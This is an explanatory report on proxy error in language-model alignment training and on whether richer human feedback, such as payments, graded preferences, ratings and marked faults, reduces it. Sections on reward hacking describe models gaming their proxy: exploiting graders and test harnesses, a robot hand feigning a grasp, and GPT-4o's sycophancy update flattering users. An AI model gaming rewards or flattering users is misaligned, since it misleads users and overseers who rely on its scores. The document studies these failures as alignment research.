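# Richer Feedback in AI Alignment Training: Does It Reduce Proxy Error or Move It?

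## Proxy error and what more detailed feedback adds

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people find useful. The *target* of this second stage is what developers and users want from the model, which nobody can measure directly. Developers therefore choose something they can measure, the *proxy reward*, and train the model to increase that instead. *Proxy error*, or simply the gap, is the difference between what the proxy reward favours and what the target favours. For example, a chatbot's proxy reward may favour long, flattering replies when short, frank ones would serve its users better.

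According to the survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), most large training pipelines build the proxy reward mainly from *pairwise preferences*, labels that record only which of two answers a rater thought better. Since 2025, many researchers have proposed replacing or supplementing these labels with more detailed feedback, such as grades, marks on single sentences, checklists or written comments. It is still an open question whether the extra detail removes proxy error or moves it elsewhere.

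### From two answers to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces its roots partly to economics, philosophy and optimal control. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT.

The researchers trained InstructGPT in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs (nine answers make 36). They used the pairs to train a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Finally, the language model wrote answers to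 new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy* because it gives each prompt a distribution over possible answers. Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

The step from pairs to numbers rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

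$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 73%, a lead of 2 to about 88% and a lead of 3 to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice, so the penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by 1 and 1.31 if the rejected answer leads by 1. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

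The difference between two answers' scores reflects how consistently raters choose one over the other, rather than how much better they think it is. If all raters prefer an answer because it has one fewer typo, the formula pushes the two scores as far apart as it would if the other answer had recommended a lethal dose. More comparisons of the same pair would not help, because raters would keep choosing the same answer.

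Left to itself, the policy could raise its score by drifting into text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The usual objective therefore charges for drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate.

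Two later algorithms recur in research on feedback. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that training doesn't need a separate reward model. The best policy under the objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, so one can compute a reward from the policy itself, put it into the Bradley–Terry formula and train directly on the pairs. DPO has become a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

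*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which still uses reinforcement learning. The policy generates a group of answers to one prompt (64 in the original experiments). Each answer's training signal is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO needs only a numerical score for each answer, which can come from a reward model, a software test or a *judge*, meaning a language model that grades answers.

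### When the score rises and the answers get worse

*Reward hacking* occurs when a model raises its proxy reward while moving away from the target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes the gap for a single answer as $\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$, the target's value minus the proxy's. If $\Delta$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, it does no harm, because the policy would choose the same answers under either reward. Problems arise when the proxy ranks answers differently from the target.

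In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes over-optimising a proxy from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on held-out ones, so a held-out set exposes the problem. A policy that has over-optimised a proxy scores better on that proxy even on held-out prompts, so no measurement that uses the proxy will reveal the problem.

The classic measurement of the effect is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of humans to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised a policy against a proxy, and scored the policy's answers with both the proxy and the gold model. As optimisation continued, the proxy score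 kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

They optimised in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold gain under best-of-*n* closely followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. This is a parabola, so the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. They fitted the curve on values of *n* up to 1,000, and it still held when they extended *n* to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the gain followed $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$.

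Larger proxy models raised the peak gold score. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. In this set-up, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues thought this result might depend on their settings.

Dropping the reward model does not avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and related methods well, with GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores. It also tested a correction for answer length, since preference training is known to make answers longer. The correction changed how much quality the policy gained for a given amount of drift, but it did not reduce over-optimisation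 and may have made it worse.

More recent work has put a figure on what extra labels of the same kind can buy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They conclude that the attainable gain grows roughly as

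$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developers allow. Developers should therefore let the policy drift further only as fast as the logarithm of their data grows. The returns are meagre: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%. The exact form is less certain than the slowness, since a plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well in several settings and slightly better in some. The experiments also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and used no human labels.

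Their theorem puts an upper limit on the gain that depends on how many answers the dataset covers. The proof would still hold if raters gave each of those answers an exact score instead of comparing them, so under the theorem's assumptions, more detail about the same answers cannot raise the limit. But one of those assumptions is that the quality of one answer carries no information about the quality of any other. Much of the hope for detailed feedback is that answers do carry such information, so that a reason given for rejecting one might teach the policy something about many others.

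Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation for why the gap persists, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. People want many things from an answer, but an evaluator compresses them into one score, so answers of very different quality can get the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may both get full marks. Training then gradually shifts the model towards whichever is easier to produce. They extend the argument to AI judges, whose blind spots the trained model inherits, and to automatic checks such as software tests, which usually cover only the final result and not how the model reached it.

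Less compressed feedback would address only part of the problem the hypothesis describes. The hypothesis also holds that policies and evaluators adapt to each other during training and can come to share blind spots, which more detailed scoring does not rule out. It is more a way to organise a large body of earlier findings than a test of a prediction, but it fits the current form of the problem, which Lambert describes as models exploiting graders, test harnesses and tools instead of solving the task.

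### What one preference leaves out

Suppose a user asks how to pay off two debts. One answer is warm and well organised but gets an interest rate wrong. The other is correct and curt. The rater picks the first, and the dataset gains one bit of information. It does not contain:

- how much better the rater thought the chosen answer was
- which part of either answer mattered (the wrong rate sits in a single sentence)
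- which quality decided the matter, whether warmth, layout or accuracy
- why the rater weighed things that way
- what happened afterwards, for instance whether the user followed the plan and paid more than necessary

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* sorts the alternatives by how raters express a judgement. *Ordinal* feedback gives an order, *cardinal* feedback gives amounts, and *linguistic* feedback uses words.

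| Form of feedback | What the rater supplies | What it can add to a single preference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | A choice between two answers, or a ranking of several | More order, still no amounts |
| Cardinal, one score | A number or grade for the whole answer | How much better |
| Cardinal, several scores | A grade for each named quality, often under written criteria | Which quality |
| Linguistic, prescriptive | An edit or a rewritten answer | Which part, and what should replace it |
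| Linguistic, descriptive | A comment | Why |

The survey also classifies feedback by features other than its form. Feedback can apply to a finished answer or to each step towards it, and it can cover one reply or a long exchange with many actions. It can come from paid raters, users' behaviour, another model, or the outside world, as when a computer runs code that a model has written. Several of these sources can provide knowledge of consequences, but a rater who grades an answer on the spot does not have it.

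Each type of detailed feedback has a drawback. Raters use number scales inconsistently, and some give mostly middle scores. Ranking gets more tiring as the list gets longer. A comment helps only if the model, or whoever turns it into a training signal, interprets it correctly.

The survey includes a small test of how much the richer forms add. It uses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several people judged each pair of answers and gave a choice, a score and written reasons. The test measured how well each kind of feedback from one annotator predicted the majority's choice. The annotator's choice alone carried most of the usable information, and scores and comments added only a little. This is discouraging for anyone who expects detailed feedback to add much, but the test favours the simple choice because the target was also a choice between the two answers. Comments did better at predicting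 how strongly the annotator preferred one answer, supplying about 0.89 bits of information, while shuffled comments supplied none.

Much of the detail that raters provide never reaches the policy, so a method may collect rich feedback and still train on something close to a binary preference. Raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of the same course that almost everyone reduces such grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. He adds that richer kinds of feedback are harder to collect and that developers seldom use them extensively. According to the survey, researchers also often reduce critiques and step-by-step labels to a single number.

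### Specification, judgement and generalisation error

Proxy error can enter at three points between the target and the trained policy.

*Specification error* arises when the feedback asks for the wrong thing or leaves something out. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks show whether a user liked a reply, and people sometimes like being agreed with. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes in the update together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

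OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good and the users in its trial liked the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, so the clicks may not be the only cause. Still, OpenAI had added a source of human feedback to an existing mixture, and the model got worse. Leaving something out can be just as harmful. Gao and colleagues note that theorists have shown that, under certain conditions, the loss from a proxy that ignores a relevant feature has no bound.

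*Judgement error* arises when the rater or judge answers a sound question wrongly. Gao and colleagues mention a 2017 experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The raters wanted it to grasp the ball and believed they were rewarding that. Raters can make the same mistake with text, for example by preferring a confident false answer to a hesitant true one.

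It is hard to tell from agreement figures how common such errors are. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training set with 72% accuracy, and those of labellers outside it with 70% accuracy. Some of the disagreement among labellers must be error, but some surely reflects real differences in what people want, which more careful labelling would not remove.

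*Generalisation error* occurs when what the model learned from good feedback fails to carry over to new cases. For example, if longer answers really are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues use this example and report that they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. The falling gold scores in their main experiment are also generalisation error. The gold model both produced the labels and defined success, so every label ranked the two answers correctly, but optimising against the proxy still lowered the gold score once the policy's answers had moved far enough from those in the training data. The curves therefore contain no specification or judgement error in this sense,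 whereas training on human labels adds both.

One symptom can have any of the three causes. Overlong answers may result from instructions that never mention brevity, from raters who mistake length for thoroughness, or from a reward model that extends a sound pattern too far. We can tell these causes apart by imagining how a careful rater with plenty of time would answer the exact question posed in training. If this rater's answer differs from the target, the question was wrong. If it matches the target but the recorded label does not, the original rater made a mistake. If the labels are sound but the policy still goes wrong on new prompts or unfamiliar kinds of answer, the problem is what the model learned from the labels.

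More detailed feedback most directly addresses the first kind of error. Asking a judge separately about accuracy, for example, adds it to the reward, whereas a judge asked only which answer is better may overlook it. But more questions also create more chances for error. A judge using a list of twenty criteria can be wrong in twenty ways about every answer, and training may push hardest on whichever criterion the judge marks most leniently.

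## Asking raters how much better one answer is

The simplest addition to a pairwise preference is its strength. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no amount of purely ordinal data can reliably identify the best model, and argue that developers therefore need to know how strong raters' preferences are. They propose asking raters how much money a better answer would be worth to them, and test the idea on more than 25,000 human judgements.

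### Two developers with the same data

Suppose a developer must choose between models A and B, whose answers differ in quality on only two prompts. The first asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and A identifies a dangerous interaction that B misses. The second asks for a birthday poem, and B writes the better one. The dataset records one win for each model.

Whether A or B is the better model depends on who is choosing:

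| Developer | Value of A's better medical answer | Value of B's better poem | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health service | 100 | 1 | A |
| Greeting-card company | 1 | 5 | B |

The two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, so they would collect identical data. Given that data and the same two candidate models, an algorithm must pick the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them. Further comparisons would not help, because the developers would agree on those too. Whitfill and Slocum's proof generalizes this argument.

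The argument applies only when prompts conflict, so that one model is better on one prompt and another model is better on the other. If one model were better on both, knowing the order of the answers would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum saw signs of such conflicts when they tracked 100 validation examples during an ordinary DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

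The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinal data would mislead a real developer. It also treats each comparison as having a fixed answer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that if a person's choices vary as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, repeating each comparison enough times would recover that person's utilities. Whitfill and Slocum reply that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, and that how consistently someone prefers an answer is a poor guide to how much the difference matters.

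Data pooled from many people lose information even under the formula. Gölz and colleagues give each user their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and a number $b$ for how sharply choices follow them. At $b=5$, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time. If each user supplies one comparison, then for any algorithm there is some population in which the best policy would deliver at least

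$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

times the average utility of the policy the algorithm picks. At $b=5$ that is a factor of about 2.5. Standard RLHF can do far worse, with a loss that grows exponentially in $b$ when training has to stay near the starting model. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback essentially achieves the lower bound. So some of RLHF's loss in this setting comes from the algorithm, and richer data is not the only way to reduce it.

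### Putting a price on the better answer

Whitfill and Slocum borrow their remedy from experimental economics. A labeller puts the better answer on top and enters her *willingness to pay*, the most she would spend to get it instead of the other one. At any higher price she would rather keep the money and take the worse answer. If $w$ is the amount for moving from answer $y$ to answer $y'$, the reward model minimises the sum over all pairs of

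$$\left(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\right)^2$$

The Bradley–Terry penalty keeps shrinking as the preferred answer's lead grows, whereas the squared error is smallest when the lead equals the number the labeller entered. If a labeller enters 5, leads of 4 and 6 both receive a penalty of 1. Whitfill and Slocum also derive Cardinal Direct Preference Optimization (CDPO), which needs no separate reward model and applies the same squared error to the reward difference that DPO computes from the policy.

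They prove that maximising this reward always selects the most preferred model available, under some demanding assumptions. The data must cover every prompt and every pair of answers. Labellers must truthfully report what the improvement is worth to them. Utility must be linear in money, so that one $5 improvement is worth as much as five $1 improvements.

Under the coverage assumption, the data contain every possible answer, so the reward model never has to extrapolate. The theorem therefore excludes the generalisation error that caused over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiment. It does show that ratings of how much better one answer is contain the information that orderings lack. In this report's terms, asking only which answer is better is a specification error, and asking how much better corrects it.

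To collect the amounts, Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers. The prompts and answers came from an Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. The labellers estimated that entering an amount added 6–10% to the time each pair took. The amounts look sensible in two examples picked at random from the high and low ends. A labeller put 6.34 on a real answer about data structures over a spreadsheet error message, and 0.13 on a more formal and informative account of the nuclear family.

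### Three experiments

The first experiment measured which model people prefer overall, which is what the theorem is about. Whitfill and Slocum built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to compare the models as wholes. They then used either DPO or CDPO to train a single parameter that mixed the two models, and checked which model got more weight. CDPO gave more weight to the labeller's choice in 90.3% of 401 trials, and DPO did so in 83.3%.

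The difference comes entirely from the 48 trials in which the methods disagreed. CDPO was right in 92% of those and DPO in 33% (the figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counts as right when the labeller is indifferent). This is the best evidence in the paper because it compares the methods against direct human judgements of whole models. However, Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one because it looked promising, so the effect may be somewhat overstated.

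In the second experiment, a reward model scored pairs of answers in place of people. CDPO trained on the difference between the scores, while DPO trained only on which score was higher. CDPO's policy, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, gained about 50% more mean reward over the starting model than DPO's did. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with a wide gap in score. But the same reward model supplied the labels and graded the results, so the score differences contained no judgement error. The experiment shows how much exact differences would help if people could supply them.

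The third experiment used the real payments and the same training procedure.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred answer, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred answer, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Preferred answer, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred answer, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
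| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Whitfill and Slocum predicted this pattern. CDPO gets no more pairs right overall, but it does better on the ones people say matter and worse on style. If the labellers' amounts are right, the gain is worth the loss in style. The weighted score is an easy test for CDPO, however, because it uses the same kind of payments that CDPO trained on. Claude's importance ratings are more independent, and they show a similar gain of 3 points.

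The absolute scores are low. When all pairs count equally, both methods hardly beat the 50% expected from guessing. On Arena-Hard, CDPO won about two more comparisons in every hundred. Whitfill and Slocum correctly describe this as almost 55% more wins, but both models still lost more than nine times in ten. They give no margins of error for this experiment. The style figures equal two thirds and five ninths, so they may be based on few pairs.

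The results also depend heavily on $\beta$, the strength of the pull towards the starting model. At 0.01, CDPO's unweighted score was 65.0% against DPO's 50.0%. At 0.25, both scored 34.0%, worse than guessing. CDPO led on the payment-weighted score at all three settings tested. That lead supports the claim that payments push training towards the pairs labellers care about, but it is weak evidence that the resulting chatbot is better overall.

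### Are the amounts accurate?

The payments in the study were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing a 2005 meta-analysis as finding that hypothetical and real payments are not very different. If raters exaggerated every amount by the same factor, the best model would stay the same. Exaggeration could change the result if it varied from pair to pair, for instance if people named large sums for medical accuracy because that seemed responsible.

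Economists have ways of attaching real money to such answers. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked participants to bid for weekly subscriptions to four AI assistants, then picked one assistant at random and sold the subscription at cost price to anyone who had bid at least that much. A bid affected whether a participant bought but not the price, so it was best to bid what the subscription was worth to them. This works for subscriptions, but it is much harder to sell someone a correction to one answer to a stranger's question.

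A student and a surgeon may also care equally about an error but name very different sums because one is wealthier. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. This removes the effect of wealth, but it assumes that all labellers care equally, on average, about the pairs they saw. If a labeller saw mostly trivial pairs, her amounts will be inflated. The theorem doesn't help here because it covers only the developer's preferences, not how to pool several people's.

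Even one person's amounts may not be proportional to value. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, considers a related measure, what someone would accept to switch to the option they rejected. If people answer in money, the order of these amounts can depend on how the value of money changes as people have more of it, and small amounts are the most likely to be misordered. The amounts also can't be checked against an outside standard, because none exists. *LifeVal* (2026) compared people's stated willingness to pay for AI help in various activities with household spending, wages and reported emotions, and found only a moderate correlation ($R^2$ of about 0.4).

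The stated amounts are also noisy. On a small set of shared pairs, Whitfill and Slocum's labellers agreed about 67% of the time, and only one person labelled each training pair, so careless entries were not averaged out. The labellers earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which rewarded guessing the usual answer over reporting their own. Still, the amounts carry some information. On held-out pairs, CDPO's reward differences predicted the stated payments with 56% less squared error than DPO's, though some advantage was expected because CDPO was trained on that scale.

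### When ratings and rankings disagree

Researchers had long avoided numerical feedback because they expected it to be inconsistent. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) provided some of the evidence. Some annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7, and others chose between the same answers in pairs. Both methods allowed ties. The researchers then checked whether the higher-rated answer also won the comparison. The two methods disagreed in 59% of 500 comparisons for human annotators, with four people judging each comparison, and in 58% of 42,000 comparisons for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

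Outright contradictions were much rarer than this suggests. Among the human judgements, the rating and the ranking favoured opposite answers in 14% of cases. In another 45%, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. Different people did the rating and the ranking, so disagreement between people accounts for some of the mismatch. Even so, the two methods matched only 41% of the time, compared with the roughly 33% expected by chance given how often each produced ties and winners.

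The inconsistent pairs tended to be close in quality, which makes the problem less serious for training. Bansal and colleagues also found that annotators sometimes judged by different standards. In one example, annotators comparing two answers preferred the denser one, while those rating answers one at a time marked it down for not following the instructions.

They also found that each kind of feedback looked better when the evaluation used the same kind. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's, the rankings model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings model by 5.3. When people rated each answer on its own, the gains were 4.3 points for the rankings model and 5 for the ratings model. This is a reason to be careful with CDPO's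 payment-weighted score.

Whitfill and Slocum respond to worries about noise by arguing that their question is still a comparison. A labeller sees both answers and puts a monetary value on the difference, so she never has to decide what a 5 out of 7 means, and the amount can't contradict her choice. They add that money is a more familiar scale than points. This format addresses the mismatch Bansal and colleagues measured, but the amounts could still be wrong.

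Results with AI judges favour scores more than the older human data did. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave weaker answers distracting features that judges tend to like. This reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of absolute scores. A forced choice can also turn a negligible difference into a definite label. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini picked winners between answers whose average scores differed by less than 0.4 on a 10-point scale, and often changed their pick when asked again.

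### Ties and graded preferences

Letting raters say "tied" or "slightly better" is cheaper than using money. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) treat such labels as estimates of how many people would prefer an answer. "Slightly better" might stand for 60%. If opinion is evenly split, "tied" is exactly right, but a rater who must choose a winner has to enter 0% or 100%, which is off by 50 points. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer scales reduce the noise in the labels a reward model learns from, provided the labels are correct on average. Their experiments supported this, and including some tied pairs also helped.

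This improves the estimate of how many people prefer an answer, but not of how much better the answer is. If one answer only corrects a typo in the other, 100% of raters would still prefer it, even though it is only slightly better.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats grades as levels of strength. Earlier methods did this with numbers chosen by hand. The developers of Meta's Llama 2, for example, tried requiring a lead of 3 points for "significantly better" and smaller leads for weaker grades. The newer method instead learns cut-points that divide the range of score differences into levels. If the cut-points are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, a difference of 2 makes the middle grade most likely (about 35%), followed by the top one (27%).

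They trained three models on two NVIDIA datasets of human grades and tested each on two benchmarks. Their best variant had the highest average in 7 of the 12 combinations, a modest win over the hand-set methods. In the one set-up where they compared errors, it made 282 mistakes, compared with 433 for plain Bradley–Terry. The wrong answer's average lead in those mistakes was also 87% smaller, but that figure is harder to interpret because the method also penalises large cut-points, which may have shrunk all the scores.

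Learned cut-points work well even when raters are consistently generous or harsh. In the researchers' tests, moving labels by one level barely changed performance. But the top grade has no upper limit, so a lethal error and a poor answer can both count as "significantly worse". Raters may also grade relative to the prompt, using the same words for a much better poem and a much better diagnosis. Whitfill and Slocum wanted to use money to measure these trade-offs.

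*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from human grades. Its method uses only the order of strengths within a group, such as one annotator's judgements, so it doesn't matter if people use the scale differently. The method was tested on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair and said whether their preference was slight or clear. Using the stated strength improved the reward model's score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points over Bradley–Terry, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.41$). Using the level of agreement among the four annotators improved it by 3.0 points. In this test, asking more people was more useful than asking each person for more detail. However, measuring agreement takes four labels per pair, and it can't distinguish a minor difference from a major one when all four annotators prefer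 the same answer.

### Adding ratings to DPO

Developers need not choose between the two kinds of label. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added preferences to a dataset that already had ratings and combined the two in training. The resulting reward model came first among more than 140 on the benchmark RewardBench in October 2024. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, do something similar for DPO. Let $\Delta$ be the reward difference that DPO computes from the policy and $g$ the gap between the two answers' ratings. One of their methods, ML-RDPO, minimises

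$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} + \frac{(g-\Delta)^2}{2V}$$

The first term is ordinary DPO. The second is CDPO's squared error, with a rating gap in place of a payment. $V$ is the assumed variance of the ratings, so a developer who distrusts the ratings sets $V$ high to rely on the preferences instead. A second method, RDPO, subtracts a multiple of $g$ from $\Delta$ inside the DPO loss, which makes the policy separate two answers further when their ratings are far apart.

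Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings can greatly reduce the data needed. Known guarantees for learning from preferences alone get exponentially worse as the range of rewards widens, while their guarantee for learning with ratings worsens only polynomially. The reason is that under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer with a reward lead of 6 wins 99.75% of the time and one with a lead of 10 wins 99.995% of the time, so telling the two leads apart takes a very large number of choices. A single accurate rating of the gap would be enough.

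They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two benchmarks, and RDPO had the highest win rate against GPT-4 in three of the six cases. ML-RDPO still beat DPO when half the ratings were missing. To test the effect of bad ratings, they swapped the scores of the chosen and rejected answers in up to 30% of the training data. RDPO got worse quickly when set to rely heavily on the ratings, but hardly changed when set to rely on them less.

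This protection depends on choosing the right level of trust, which Viano and colleagues did by trying five values on one model and keeping the best. A developer who does the same needs another measure to compare the results, and that measure will also be a proxy. The ratings in these experiments came from GPT-4, not people, and the corruption consisted of random swaps and noise. If a judge consistently overrates confident answers, though, the policy can learn to exploit that error.

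## Labelling separate faults and qualities

A developer who knows how strongly a rater prefers an answer still doesn't know which sentence or quality led to that preference. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to identify both. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, uses a separate reward model for each type of fault and rewards the policy as it finishes each part of an answer. Since then, researchers have graded separate qualities on a much larger scale and trained reward models that write corrections or comments. Separate labels also require deciding how much each fault or quality should count, which a single preference leaves to the rater.

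### Marking faults in the text

The annotators read a model's answer to a factual question, along with passages containing the relevant facts. They highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and claims that were false or unverifiable. They also noted missing information.

Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for each of these three categories. The relevance model checks every clause and the factual model checks every sentence, and both return +1 for a pass and −1 for a fault. The completeness model scores the whole answer. A policy writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the reward for the token at position $t$ is

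$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{P_{\mathrm{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Reward model $k$ has weight $w_k$ and divides the answer into $L_k$ segments, with segment $j$ ending at token $T_j^k$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, so each reward arrives at the end of its segment. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, where $a_t$ is the current token and $s_t$ is the text before it.

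The standard weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. A true sentence with two relevant clauses earns 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.1, before any reward for completeness. If the sentence is false, it still earns 0.1, because the two rewards for relevance total 0.6 and the penalty for the factual error is only 0.5.

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues varied only the timing of the rewards. They trained GPT-2 to continue web text without becoming toxic, using the automated toxicity detector Perspective as the reward model. Ordinary RLHF used one score for the whole continuation, while the fine-grained version used the change in toxicity after each sentence. The average toxicity of the worst of four samples fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. But the sentence rewards add up to the same total as the single score, apart from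 a constant, and Perspective also scored the results. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding each sentence makes a proxy easier to optimise, but not that the proxy became more accurate.

The other experiment varied the type of feedback. The same annotators either marked the faults in one answer or compared four answers in pairs, and both tasks took about six minutes per question. On 200 test questions, annotators judged the fine-grained policy's answer more complete than the ordinary RLHF policy's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They also found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in the fine-grained policy's answers. Ordinary RLHF also reduced factual errors, but its answers contained more irrelevant or repetitive text than the starting model's.

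However, when annotators compared the answers' overall quality, they preferred the fine-grained policy on 61 questions (30.5%) and the ordinary one on 49 (24.5%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

There is stronger evidence that narrower questions are easier to answer. Annotators agreed more about individual faults than about which answer was better. The completeness model predicted comparisons with 70.9% accuracy, while the model trained on overall preferences reached 57.2%. In this task, asking about specific faults seems to have reduced judgement error.

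### Grading several qualities

Fine-grained labels have to suit the task, so someone must define the faults again for each new task. A more general approach is to grade every answer on the same few qualities, as the chip maker NVIDIA did in its HelpSteer datasets. *HelpSteer* (2023) has 37,000 samples with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the same five qualities but had at least three people grade each answer from 0 to 4. Its reward models return five numbers instead of one.

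One argument for separate grades is that training a reward model to predict verbosity as well as quality helps it distinguish length from quality.

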